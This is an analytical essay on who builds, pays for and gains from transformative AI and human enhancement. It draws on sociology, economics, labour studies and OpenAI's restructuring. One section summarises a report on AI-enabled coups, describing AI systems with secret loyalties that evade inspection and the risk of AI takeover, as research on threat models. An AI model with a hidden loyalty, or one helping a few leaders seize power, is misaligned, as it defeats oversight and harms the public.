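# Corporate and Military Control of Transformative AI and Human Enhancement: Whose Interests Are Served?

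## The argument and four questions that test it

Large companies and armed forces fund much of the work on the most powerful new technologies. Critics argue that the results will serve those funders first. This argument developed in the United States in the 1950s and was initially about the arms industry and the officials who dealt with it. Later writers applied it to genetics and robotics, and then to artificial intelligence (AI).

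The argument now centres on two kinds of technology. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Human enhancement means using drugs, devices or genetics to raise abilities above the normal healthy range, rather than to treat illness. For example, a pill that restores a sick person's attention counts as enhancement when a healthy student takes it before an exam.

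Here, an elite is the small group of people who hold the top decision-making posts in large companies, the armed forces or the state. A narrow interest is an aim that serves the developer, its owners or its sponsor, regardless of its effect on everyone else. A firm that sells a useful medicine at a profit is therefore pursuing a narrow interest, even though its patients may benefit greatly.

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

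1. Transformative AI and human enhancement take a great deal of capital and data, and often secrecy.
2. Large companies and armed forces have these things, and hardly anyone else does.
3. Companies answer to profit, and armed forces answer to military advantage.
4. So the technologies will serve profit and military advantage first.

The argument is about position and incentive, so it doesn't require anyone to be wicked. Decent people in the same posts would face the same pressures. The weak spot is the word "first", which can mean that the developers' aims determine the order of work, with others benefiting along the way. It can also mean that the developers gain at other people's expense, a much stronger claim that the premises do not establish.

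### Where the premises come from

The claim about who holds the means comes from the sociologist C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956). Mills wrote that American power had generally changed hands without soldiers in the streets, through shifts in the relative positions of political, economic and military institutions. He argued that the people at the top of these three hierarchies occupied the "strategic command posts" of society. Holding those posts mattered more to him than the decisions made in them, since a failure to act from such a position can have larger consequences than an act. Elwell, in *C. Wright Mills on the Power Elite*, summarises Mills as saying that as the great bureaucracies grew and centralised, fewer people ran them and their decisions affected far more people.

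Mills also thought these people were much alike. The reference publisher EBSCO describes executives joining the president's cabinet and retired generals going into business. The claim that they agree about what to do is a separate one, and it is harder to establish than the claim that they hold the posts. A general and a chief executive may have attended the same school and share the same values, yet still disagree about a contract.

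In his farewell broadcast as president on 17 January 1961, Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of the military-industrial complex. The transcript in the National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, also contains a less famous warning about science. Eisenhower observed that research had become more complex and costly, and that the federal government directed or paid for a rising share of it. He said that teams in laboratories had overshadowed the solitary inventor and that a government contract had virtually replaced curiosity. He warned that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars and, conversely, that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

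Eisenhower called the need for an arms industry imperative. The country had three and a half million people in its defence establishment, and he looked to alert citizens to keep it consistent with peaceful goals. He worried that something necessary could still gather influence around it, whether or not anyone intended it.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, contrasts genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which government laboratories had developed largely for military use. The newer technologies, he writes, have clear commercial uses and "are being developed almost exclusively by corporate enterprises", under financial incentives and competitive pressure. He adds that there is no profit in publicising the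 dangers. "Almost exclusively" was too strong even in 2000, since a public project was in the middle of sequencing the human genome. The essay also reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about a "tiny elite" who control the machines and no longer need the masses. Joy condemns Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in his reasoning on this one point.

Alexander Thomas, of the University of East London, bases his critique of transhumanism mainly on competition. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. *Super-intelligence and eternal life* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of students who take performance-enhancing pills. Once some students get better marks that way, the freedom to enhance oneself becomes pressure on the others to keep up. States put the same pressure on one another. Thomas's example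 is the attempt by DARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the US military, to create "metabolically dominant soldiers".

In a later book, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas (2024) argues that the values transhumanists profess, such as inclusivity and plurality, cannot be realized while capitalist competition and rival states direct the technology. On this view, the system itself makes the technology serve narrow interests, because a director who wanted something else would lose ground to one who did not. The argument is strong in that finding well-meaning executives would not refute it, but it is also hard to test, because almost any outcome can be attributed to the system.

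The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, applied this argument to AI in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The report describes AI as fundamentally a concentration of power in those firms. Of the challengers that had seemed about to upset the market two years earlier, it still counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the leaders, but Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. The report argues that even the direction of research follows from ownership, because the belief that bigger models are better suits the firms that own the computers and the data.

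AI Now goes much further, arguing that the benefits go to companies and not to workers or the public, and that AI in practice "consistently" makes everyday people's lives worse. It supports this with a decade's record of harms in areas such as workplace management and immigration enforcement. That record can show that harm happens and follows a pattern, but not whether it outweighs the benefits, because it leaves out people who ended up better off. AI Now does not treat the outcome as fixed. It calls the industry's power inflated and open to disruption, and points to antitrust cases against Google and Meta.

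### A small group that needs nobody else

Mills described a country in which power shifted without a coup. The most extreme version of the concern comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could enable one. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems of the day), heads of state and military officials, who correspond to Mills's three hierarchies.

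The summary of Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers for military force and civil servants for government. People in those jobs can refuse, leak or desert. Highly capable AI could remove the need for them. Forethought describes a workforce of AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, and systems with secret loyalties that inspectors would struggle to detect. A few senior officials might also get sole access to the strongest capabilities and use them to build up power until a coup became possible, even in an established democracy.

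When announcing *AI-enabled coups* online, one of its authors rated the risk as comparable in importance to AI systems themselves taking over. The risk of a coup depends on how capable the systems are. If they still need people at important steps, the need for human cooperation remains a check on those who control them, leaving the ordinary problem of concentrated influence. If they do not, the technology would serve its holders first, and everyone else would also lose the means to object.

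### The reply from falling prices

The best-known answer comes from the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), who drafted it in an email of 25 July 1998 for a list of frequently asked questions. He wrote that new technologies start expensive and become cheap. Experimental medical procedures go first to research subjects and the very rich, then become routine, more effective and cheaper, and more people get them. Vaccines went through all these stages and reached people in very poor countries.

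Bostrom (2003), the version published in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, keeps the pattern but concedes more. It grants that a treatment that amplified intelligence might at first cost so much that only the wealthiest could buy it, and the well-off would then become even smarter and richer. Bostrom's remedy is progressive taxation and public provision, including genetic enhancement under social security, and he thinks a ban would be misguided. He says that technology enlarges the pie and that how to divide it remains an old political problem. The 1998 draft said more harshly that people or countries who resist change "will be left behind", a line the later answer omits.

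The pattern has held for a great many products. It is also a fair answer to Thomas, who finds it hard to conceive of enhancements that everyone could enjoy, but it is a weaker answer to his point about pressure. Bostrom himself separates improvements that are good to have in any case, such as health, from those that mostly give an advantage over other people, such as height. When an improvement of the second kind becomes cheap, more people have to buy it and nobody gets ahead. Cheaper pills would therefore make things harder for the student who prefers not to take them.

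Control is the larger gap. The price a buyer pays does not show who chose what to develop, who sets the terms of use, who sees the data or who can withdraw the product. A vaccine works without its maker's further consent once a nurse has given it, but a company can shut down an AI service that runs on its computers, even if the customer paid little.

Bostrom's writing supports this. The FAQ lists a superintelligence built to serve one person or a small group, "such as its programmers or the corporation that commissioned it", among the threats that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Falling prices would not protect against this, because the holder could gain a lead that later buyers would never make up. Bostrom also ends the 1998 email by asking whether leaders can agree to prevent hostile military uses, and calls the political part the "really tricky" one.

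### Joy's two fears

For Joy, the worst danger begins if prices do fall and the technology spreads. Earlier in his essay he writes that the accidents and abuses of the new technologies are "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and protected information, but a person with the right knowledge might engineer a plague.

This seems to contradict both Joy's later passage on corporate development and the premise that these technologies require great capital and secrecy. The claims are compatible if a technology is expensive to invent but cheap to copy. Joy remarks that ideas, unlike uranium, do not have to be mined. A few organizations would then control the technology during development, but many people could obtain it afterwards. Wide release would weaken corporate or military control, but it would also make the technology available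 to someone with a grudge. Anyone worried about both concentrated control and misuse by individuals has to decide which is worse for the technology in question, and the answer for chatbots may not apply to pathogens.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity would stop developing the most dangerous technologies. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that inspection would be harder for technologies that have both commercial and military uses and that firms guard as trade secrets. Bostrom thinks a worldwide ban is unrealistic and likely to weaken those who comply relative to those who cheat. He would instead influence the order of development so that defences come before weapons. For technologies with decisive military uses that no one can verifiably ban, he suggests faster development "in countries we regard as responsible".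 In practice, that puts these technologies back under the control of the governments and armed forces with which the argument started.

Davidson and colleagues look for a middle course between one holder of AI and a million. They want AI projects to share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Several holders can check one another, and they are easier to watch than a million. But as Joy saw, the number of holders may not stay small if the systems are easy to copy.

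### Three claims that travel together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that elites build the technology, that they do so for their own benefit, and that other people are worse off as a result. Elites could build the technology without seeking their own benefit, and even if they do seek it, other people need not be worse off.

Military funding can serve civilians, as it did in Joy's own career. After graduate school he took a job with DARPA, putting the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system on the internet and making it reliable. The agency presumably had its own reasons for paying, but civilians around the world have used the internet since. The atomic bomb, as Joy describes it, is an example of military work that harmed civilians. Fear that Hitler might get the weapon first drove the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and Joy thinks the work continued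 after Germany's defeat mostly from momentum. Private profit doesn't explain what happened to the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who lost everything.

If its premises hold, the basic argument supports the claims about who builds the technology and for what aim. The claim that others lose requires a further condition. The developer might charge monopoly prices or use the product as a weapon. The product might also start a race that leaves everyone where they started, or be imposed on people who cannot refuse it. Whether any of these conditions holds is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a language model and a brain implant.

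### The four questions and their evidence

Four questions help separate the claims: who builds and pays for the technology, what its purpose is, who decides on its use, and who gains and who loses from it.

Evidence about who builds and pays for these technologies supports the concern if a few incumbents (organisations that already hold the money, equipment or contracts) do most of the work and outsiders cannot match them. Companies' measured share of leading AI models is evidence of this kind. A comparable product from a public body, a university or a small newcomer would weaken the concern, especially if it was made at low cost. Funding alone is weaker evidence than critics often suppose, because a sponsor may pay for a technology and then lose all say over it, as happened with the internet.

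Aims are harder to observe. Mission statements are easy to write, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the stated purpose conflicts with profit or military advantage. The concern grows stronger if a company drops a promise once it becomes expensive, and weaker if the company gives up a large contract to keep its promise and goes on keeping it. Some doubt will remain even then, since a reputation for being principled can also be profitable. Armed forces have mixed aims too, since work meant to keep soldiers fighting may also heal them.

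The test for decisions on use is whether anyone outside the small group has ever changed one. Secret terms support the concern, as do choices that no court, legislature or customer can reverse. A regulator's order that a company obeyed counts against it, as does a staff protest that ended a project. A law that no one has yet enforced is weak evidence either way. Mills's remark about the failure to act implies that decisions to hold a product back belong here as much as decisions to release it. When a government overrules a company, that may ease the worry about corporate power while strengthening the military.

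Testing the argument requires comparing gains with losses. A developer can profit while users benefit far more, and the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only a small part of the value they create. Persistently high prices would support the concern, as would harm to people who had no say and got nothing in return. Falling prices and wide use among poorer people would count against it, though less so for goods that are valuable only because they put their users ahead of others. Both gains and losses should be measured against what would otherwise have happened. Patients cured by a company's drug still lost something by the company's success if a public laboratory would otherwise have offered a drug at half the price, but not if there would otherwise have been no drug.

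## Generative AI: who builds it, who pays and who gains

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text, images or computer code on request. Economists have begun to measure who makes them, what users gain from them and how they may be affecting jobs. The figures on the makers are fairly solid. Those on gains and losses need more explanation, partly because most people use chatbots for free, so prices don't show how much users value them.

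### Companies make nearly all the leading models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models in 2025, using a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies alone made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, universities alone made one, and other bodies made two. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, looking for technical advances, historical importance or many citations. The list is therefore incomplete, and a modest university model that a few hospitals rely on might never appear. A small update and a hugely expensive new system also count as one model each. But the concern is about the most capable systems, which the list is meant to include.

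Companies also own most of the computing power in large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) classifies a cluster as private if a company owns it and public if a government or university does. Mixed clusters have both kinds of owner, or are private projects that received more than 25% of their funding from a government. Weighted by performance, the private share rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

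Companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do, so the true private share may be higher. Governments can also keep machines secret, which would have the opposite effect. A university can use a cluster it doesn't own by renting time on it through the cloud, but it then depends on the owner's prices and terms, so the owner keeps some control over that use.

AI research was shifting from universities to industry well before ChatGPT. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that 21% of new North American PhDs specialising in AI went to industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the ten largest models, averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These figures select models by size, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's list. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out.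 By comparison, companies have funded only about half of pharmaceutical research in recent decades, and governments and non-profits have funded the rest.

Ahmed and his co-authors worried that there might be no public-minded alternative when one was needed, and that outsiders might be unable to check what companies had built. They didn't think universities needed any particular share of the work. Their worry about outside checks has proved well founded. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest systems.

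There is some evidence, however, that a small outsider can come close to a large company on some tests. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The institute achieved this by carefully selecting and cleaning its data. These benchmarks leave out much of what a model can do.

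The builders are also divided. American organisations produced 50 of the notable models and Chinese ones 30, and the two countries' companies answer to rival governments. They also depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that none of them controls and that makes almost every leading AI chip. So the evidence supports the claim that a few incumbents build the technology, but gives much less support to the idea that they act together.

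### Customers pay far more than armed forces do

The visible money for generative AI comes mostly from commercial customers, rather than from the government contracts that Eisenhower worried research would depend on. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who estimate that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI in 2024.

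In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for a maximum of $800 million in total. Even if the Pentagon spent all of it in a single year, the $7 billion in commercial sales would be nearly nine times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different years and different companies (one includes Microsoft, the other xAI). It probably understates the gap, since commercial sales have grown a great deal since 2024 and the Pentagon may spend less than the maximum.

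*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast by the research firm Gartner that puts worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at $14.2 billion for 2025. That is about 18 times the same $800 million.

A company with this mix of customers has strong reasons to build for office workers, programmers and subscribers, and could survive losing one military contract. On this evidence, profit drives the development of generative AI much more than military advantage does. The armed forces still matter, because they can adapt a product that civilians have already paid to develop, which is cheaper than commissioning one. A government also has more power to reward or punish the company than its spending alone would give it, because it writes the rules under which the company sells to everyone else.

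Classified spending could change the ratio. Governments don't publish secret contracts, and military users may also get access to a model through a cloud company or an arms manufacturer, in which case the sale would not appear in the laboratory's own contracts. Hidden purchases would have to exceed $6 billion a year to bring the military total up to the $7 billion. A company would find it hard to leave sums that large out of its total revenue, although that total need not identify the buyer.

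Older comparisons of public and private spending on AI have a similar omission. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compared more than $340 billion of worldwide industry spending on AI in 2021 with $1.5 billion from US government agencies. The $1.5 billion excludes defence, so it shows only how little civilian agencies spent.

Revenue figures also leave out investors, who pay for development before customers do. The largest include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the backers that the AI Now Institute pointed to. These firms also sell computing power, so they can gain from a laboratory's growth even in years when the laboratory makes a loss.

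### How much of the value innovators keep

Companies build AI for profit, but others may gain from it too. The best-known evidence on how innovators and everyone else have divided the gains from innovation is Nordhaus's 2004 estimate. He found that after the Second World War, innovators in the US economy outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. The rest went to others, mostly through lower prices.

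NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's paper, explains how he arrived at such a small number. He measured only the profit above a normal return on investment and risk. He estimated that innovators captured 7% of the social gain in the first year, and that this extra profit then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea and better products arrived, while society continued to benefit.

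Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society. In the first year the innovator keeps $7. In the second it keeps $5.60, and in the third $4.48. After ten years it has kept about $31 out of $1,000, or 3.1%, and the share goes on falling because the profit is fading while the benefit is not. (This sum ignores interest, which a full calculation has to include.)

Nordhaus tested the estimate, which looks implausibly low, against company accounts. Over four decades, non-financial corporations had earned an average after-tax return of 5.9% a year on their capital, very close to what the capital cost them. If innovators had kept most of the value they created, profits should have been much higher.

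Nordhaus also applied his analysis to the internet boom. If the new technology companies could keep 90% of the gains from a burst of productivity, they would be worth about $6 trillion more, which is close to how much their value rose between 1995 and 2000. With his own estimates, the figure was $400 billion. He suspected that investors had overestimated how much of the gains the companies could keep. Anyone who now pays a high price for shares in an AI company is similarly betting that either the total gains will be enormous or the companies will keep more of them than innovators usually have.

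The 2.2% excludes normal profits, so a firm can profit from a product and still count as keeping very little of its value. It is also an average. Weather forecasters can keep almost nothing, because their knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part. Even a small share can make a few people extremely rich. If a technology created $10 trillion of value, 2.2% would be $220 billion, and the owners of three or four companies might divide most of it.

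### What users would want in exchange for giving it up

Economists have tried to measure directly the consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the value users get from it beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. They offered each person one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The shares who refused at each sum form a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value users place on a month of access.

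In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Multiplying it by about 115 million adult users and by 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. That is roughly 12 times Gartner's figure for worldwide consumer revenue, even though the surplus covers only the United States. The latest update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Between March and July the number of users grew, but the average value per user fell slightly.

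The median user would have given up the tools for about $11 a month. If every user valued them at that amount, the yearly total would be about $16 billion. Most of the surplus therefore comes from a minority who would demand large sums. The method may understate their gains, because 12% refused $500 and the calculation counts no value above that amount. Claims that users gain enormously are true of some users, but not of the typical user.

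That minority includes more than the rich. How often people use the tools best predicts how much they value them, and using them at work also raises that value. Income is only weakly linked to it, and a college degree has no clear link. This is evidence against the claim that only an elite benefits, at least within the United States. The survey covers only users, so it doesn't show much about people who never use the tools.

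People may also respond to imaginary offers differently than they would to offers of real money. A more serious problem is that the survey asks each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. A programmer might want $300 to go a month without it because her colleagues would outpace her. If they all gave it up together, she might accept much less. Part of the measured surplus could therefore be the value of keeping up with others, as with the performance pills in Thomas's example of the students. The survey can't separate that part from the rest, but keeping up with others is unlikely to explain why someone likes having a free tutor or a quick answer about a recipe.

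Prices have also moved in users' favour. The 2025 edition of Stanford's index tracked what developers paid to use a model that matched GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard multiple-choice test. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. This is an unusually fast case of the falling prices Bostrom describes, and it fits Nordhaus's account of profits shrinking as rivals catch up. But these prices are for a fixed level of ability. The best model available changes each year, and its price may not fall.

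### Why the old pattern might not hold

One reason for doubt is that Nordhaus's 20% yearly decline depended on rivals being able to copy an idea or replace it. If only a few firms can afford the computing power, their profits could last longer. At a decline of 5% a year, the innovator in the earlier example would keep about $56 of the first $1,000, not $31. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that concentration could let firms extract more value from consumers, as monopolies commonly do. The collapse in the price of GPT-3.5's abilities suggests that this had not happened by 2024, but it could still happen once weaker competitors have run out of money.

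Even at 5% a year, though, users and other firms would keep most of the value. The more serious doubt is about wages. Cheaper goods help people who have an income, and most adults get theirs from a job. In earlier waves of technology, displaced workers could move to other tasks because human abilities were so general, and employment and real wages kept growing. Nordhaus's data end in 2001 and include no technology that might replace human labour across most fields at once. If AI could do that, income that used to go to workers might go to owners of capital instead.

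Consumer surplus doesn't count lost wages. The average user gets $124.50 of value a month, or about $1,500 a year. A graduate who fails to get a job paying $40,000 loses more than 25 times as much, but still appears in the survey as a satisfied chatbot user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis. It leaves out the companies' profits and side effects such as addiction and the loss of expertise.

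The dollar figures also leave out political power, as does Bostrom's argument about falling prices. A person may value an AI system highly and still object to its maker's influence over the law, but a survey about giving up the product records only the first opinion. The figures are still good evidence against the claim that ordinary people get nothing from AI.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence of a loss concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take over, divide them into five groups and follow employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

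Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. If each set of jobs had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would have ended with 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the less exposed set. The headline figure of 19% measures this difference, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%.

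Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so these data show no sign of mass unemployment from AI. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls occurred where people used AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose where they used it to help with their work.

One explanation is that AI can replace knowledge that people write down and teach in courses, which is most of what a new graduate brings. It has more trouble replacing what people learn through years of practice. If so, the same technology would help a senior accountant and hurt the junior one she might have trained. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that the gap had grown from 15% in July 2025, but presents all of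 this as description, not proof that AI is the cause.

Working from home is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The occupations most suited to remote work are largely those most exposed to AI. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and janitors are near the bottom. Researchers who look only at AI could therefore attribute an effect of remote work to it.

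Lambert and Schindler tried to separate the effects of AI and home working on junior hiring, using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When analysed separately, exposure to each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in occupations with exposure well above average, compared with those well below. When the researchers analysed both together, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often impossible to tell from zero.

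The economist Joshua Mask found a similar pattern in pay. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting* (2026), new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work than in other occupations, but there is no consistent pay penalty in occupations with high AI exposure. The timing of the relative fall in junior hiring also weakens the AI explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter post on Lambert and Schindler's findings, notes that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

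Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the objection on their own data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of home working. They compared employment growth among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, controlling for other differences between the occupations.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
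| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for home working removes only a small part of the gap, while adjusting for education removes about half. After adjusting for all three factors, the remaining gap of eight points is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The education result is hard to interpret. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI mostly replaces knowledge learned in college, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect.

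The two teams also measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler measured the mix of junior and senior people among new hires, with data ending in 2025, while the Stanford team counted how many young people had jobs through June 2026. The gap widened in the months that only the Stanford data cover. But the payroll sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do, and some of the divergence between the occupations predates ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler also cite a Danish study, based on surveys of actual AI use and official labour records, that found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

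It would be rash to attribute all of the 19% to AI, or none of it. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects on the labour market, and the *Forked Lightning* post suggests that both explanations could be true, one after the other. When offices went remote, junior work became a series of separate digital tasks, which are the easiest kind for software to take over.

If remote work is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring, employers can do much to fix it themselves, for example by bringing beginners into the office more often. If AI is the main cause, Lambert and Schindler think more dramatic policies would be necessary. Whatever the cause, a lasting fall would leave fewer experienced workers later.

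## OpenAI: from charity to for-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders worried from the start that profit would influence its decisions, and they wrote rules to limit that influence. OpenAI added a for-profit company in 2019 and restructured that company in 2025, removing the cap on what investors could earn.

### A charity with a company inside it

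When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to AGI first. An ordinary company could hardly promise that, because it would be using its shareholders' money to help a rival.

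Elon Musk, one of the founders, contributed $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI wanted far more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later rounds.

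Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that investment earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $800 million, the investor would keep it all.

Very few investments return 100 times the money, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The founders thought AGI might make it one. Nordhaus found that innovators usually keep a few per cent of the value they create, and the cap was a precaution in case AI developers kept a larger share.

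### The board dismisses Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking the investors. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

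Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board arguably tried to in 2023, and it had the legal power, but the staff could leave with their knowledge and Microsoft could pay them to use it. Davidson and colleagues treat staff's ability to refuse as a check on an AI project's leaders, but OpenAI's staff used it to protect the chief executive from the nonprofit.

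Many employees had a financial stake in the company, but that doesn't prove money decided the matter. The board had also explained itself badly, and employees may have thought the board was wrong.

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure back to this crisis. The Decoder reports that in the following months, leading researchers including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left and warned that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety. Sutskever had been one of the four directors.

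### Why OpenAI wanted to remove the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the change, the plan called for an ordinary public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns) and a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and kept the nonprofit in charge.

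OpenAI completed the revised conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all these shareholders now own the same type of stock, with no cap on how much it can gain in value. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

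OpenAI argues that it needs these changes because a charity cannot raise the money its mission requires. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, its lawyers argued in court that advanced AI takes billions of dollars in computing and that OpenAI had never made a binding agreement to remain purely nonprofit. Investors did insist on the change. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) notes that the Japanese investment group SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion, nearly 600 times what Musk had given, on the condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring.

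The argument is convincing as an explanation of the 2019 company but less so for 2025, since OpenAI had already raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft and released ChatGPT with the cap in place. It also assumes that OpenAI must build the most capable models itself. The non-profit Allen Institute does useful research with much smaller models, and the charter's promise to help a rival implies that the mission could succeed even if OpenAI came second. If OpenAI does have to build the most capable models, though, it is hard to see who would have donated tens of billions of dollars to it.

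### What the nonprofit gained and lost

The change gave the nonprofit a share of ordinary success in place of a claim on extraordinary success. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. (The Foundation's actual percentage may be lower, because each sale of new shares dilutes the existing ones.)

For a single $10 million investment with a 100-fold limit, the nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements when the investment has grown about 135-fold, to $1.35 billion. The investor keeps $1 billion, and the nonprofit gets $350 million, about 26% of the total. The cap gives the nonprofit more than the fixed stake only if the investment grows beyond that point.

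The same calculation works for the whole company, given the combined limit on everyone's returns. The limits differed between funding rounds, and later investors negotiated theirs privately, so the table assumes a combined limit of $1 trillion.

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake | Nonprofit's part with a $1 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | $222 billion | nothing |
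| $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $250 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $351 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4 trillion |

If the combined cap were below about $630 billion, it would already have given the nonprofit more at the March valuation. The table also treats the company's full value as already paid out. The right to everything above the cap would have been worth something even at $852 billion, because the company might keep growing.

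The Foundation kept part of its claim on extreme growth. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but doesn't give the amount, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the old claim it replaces.

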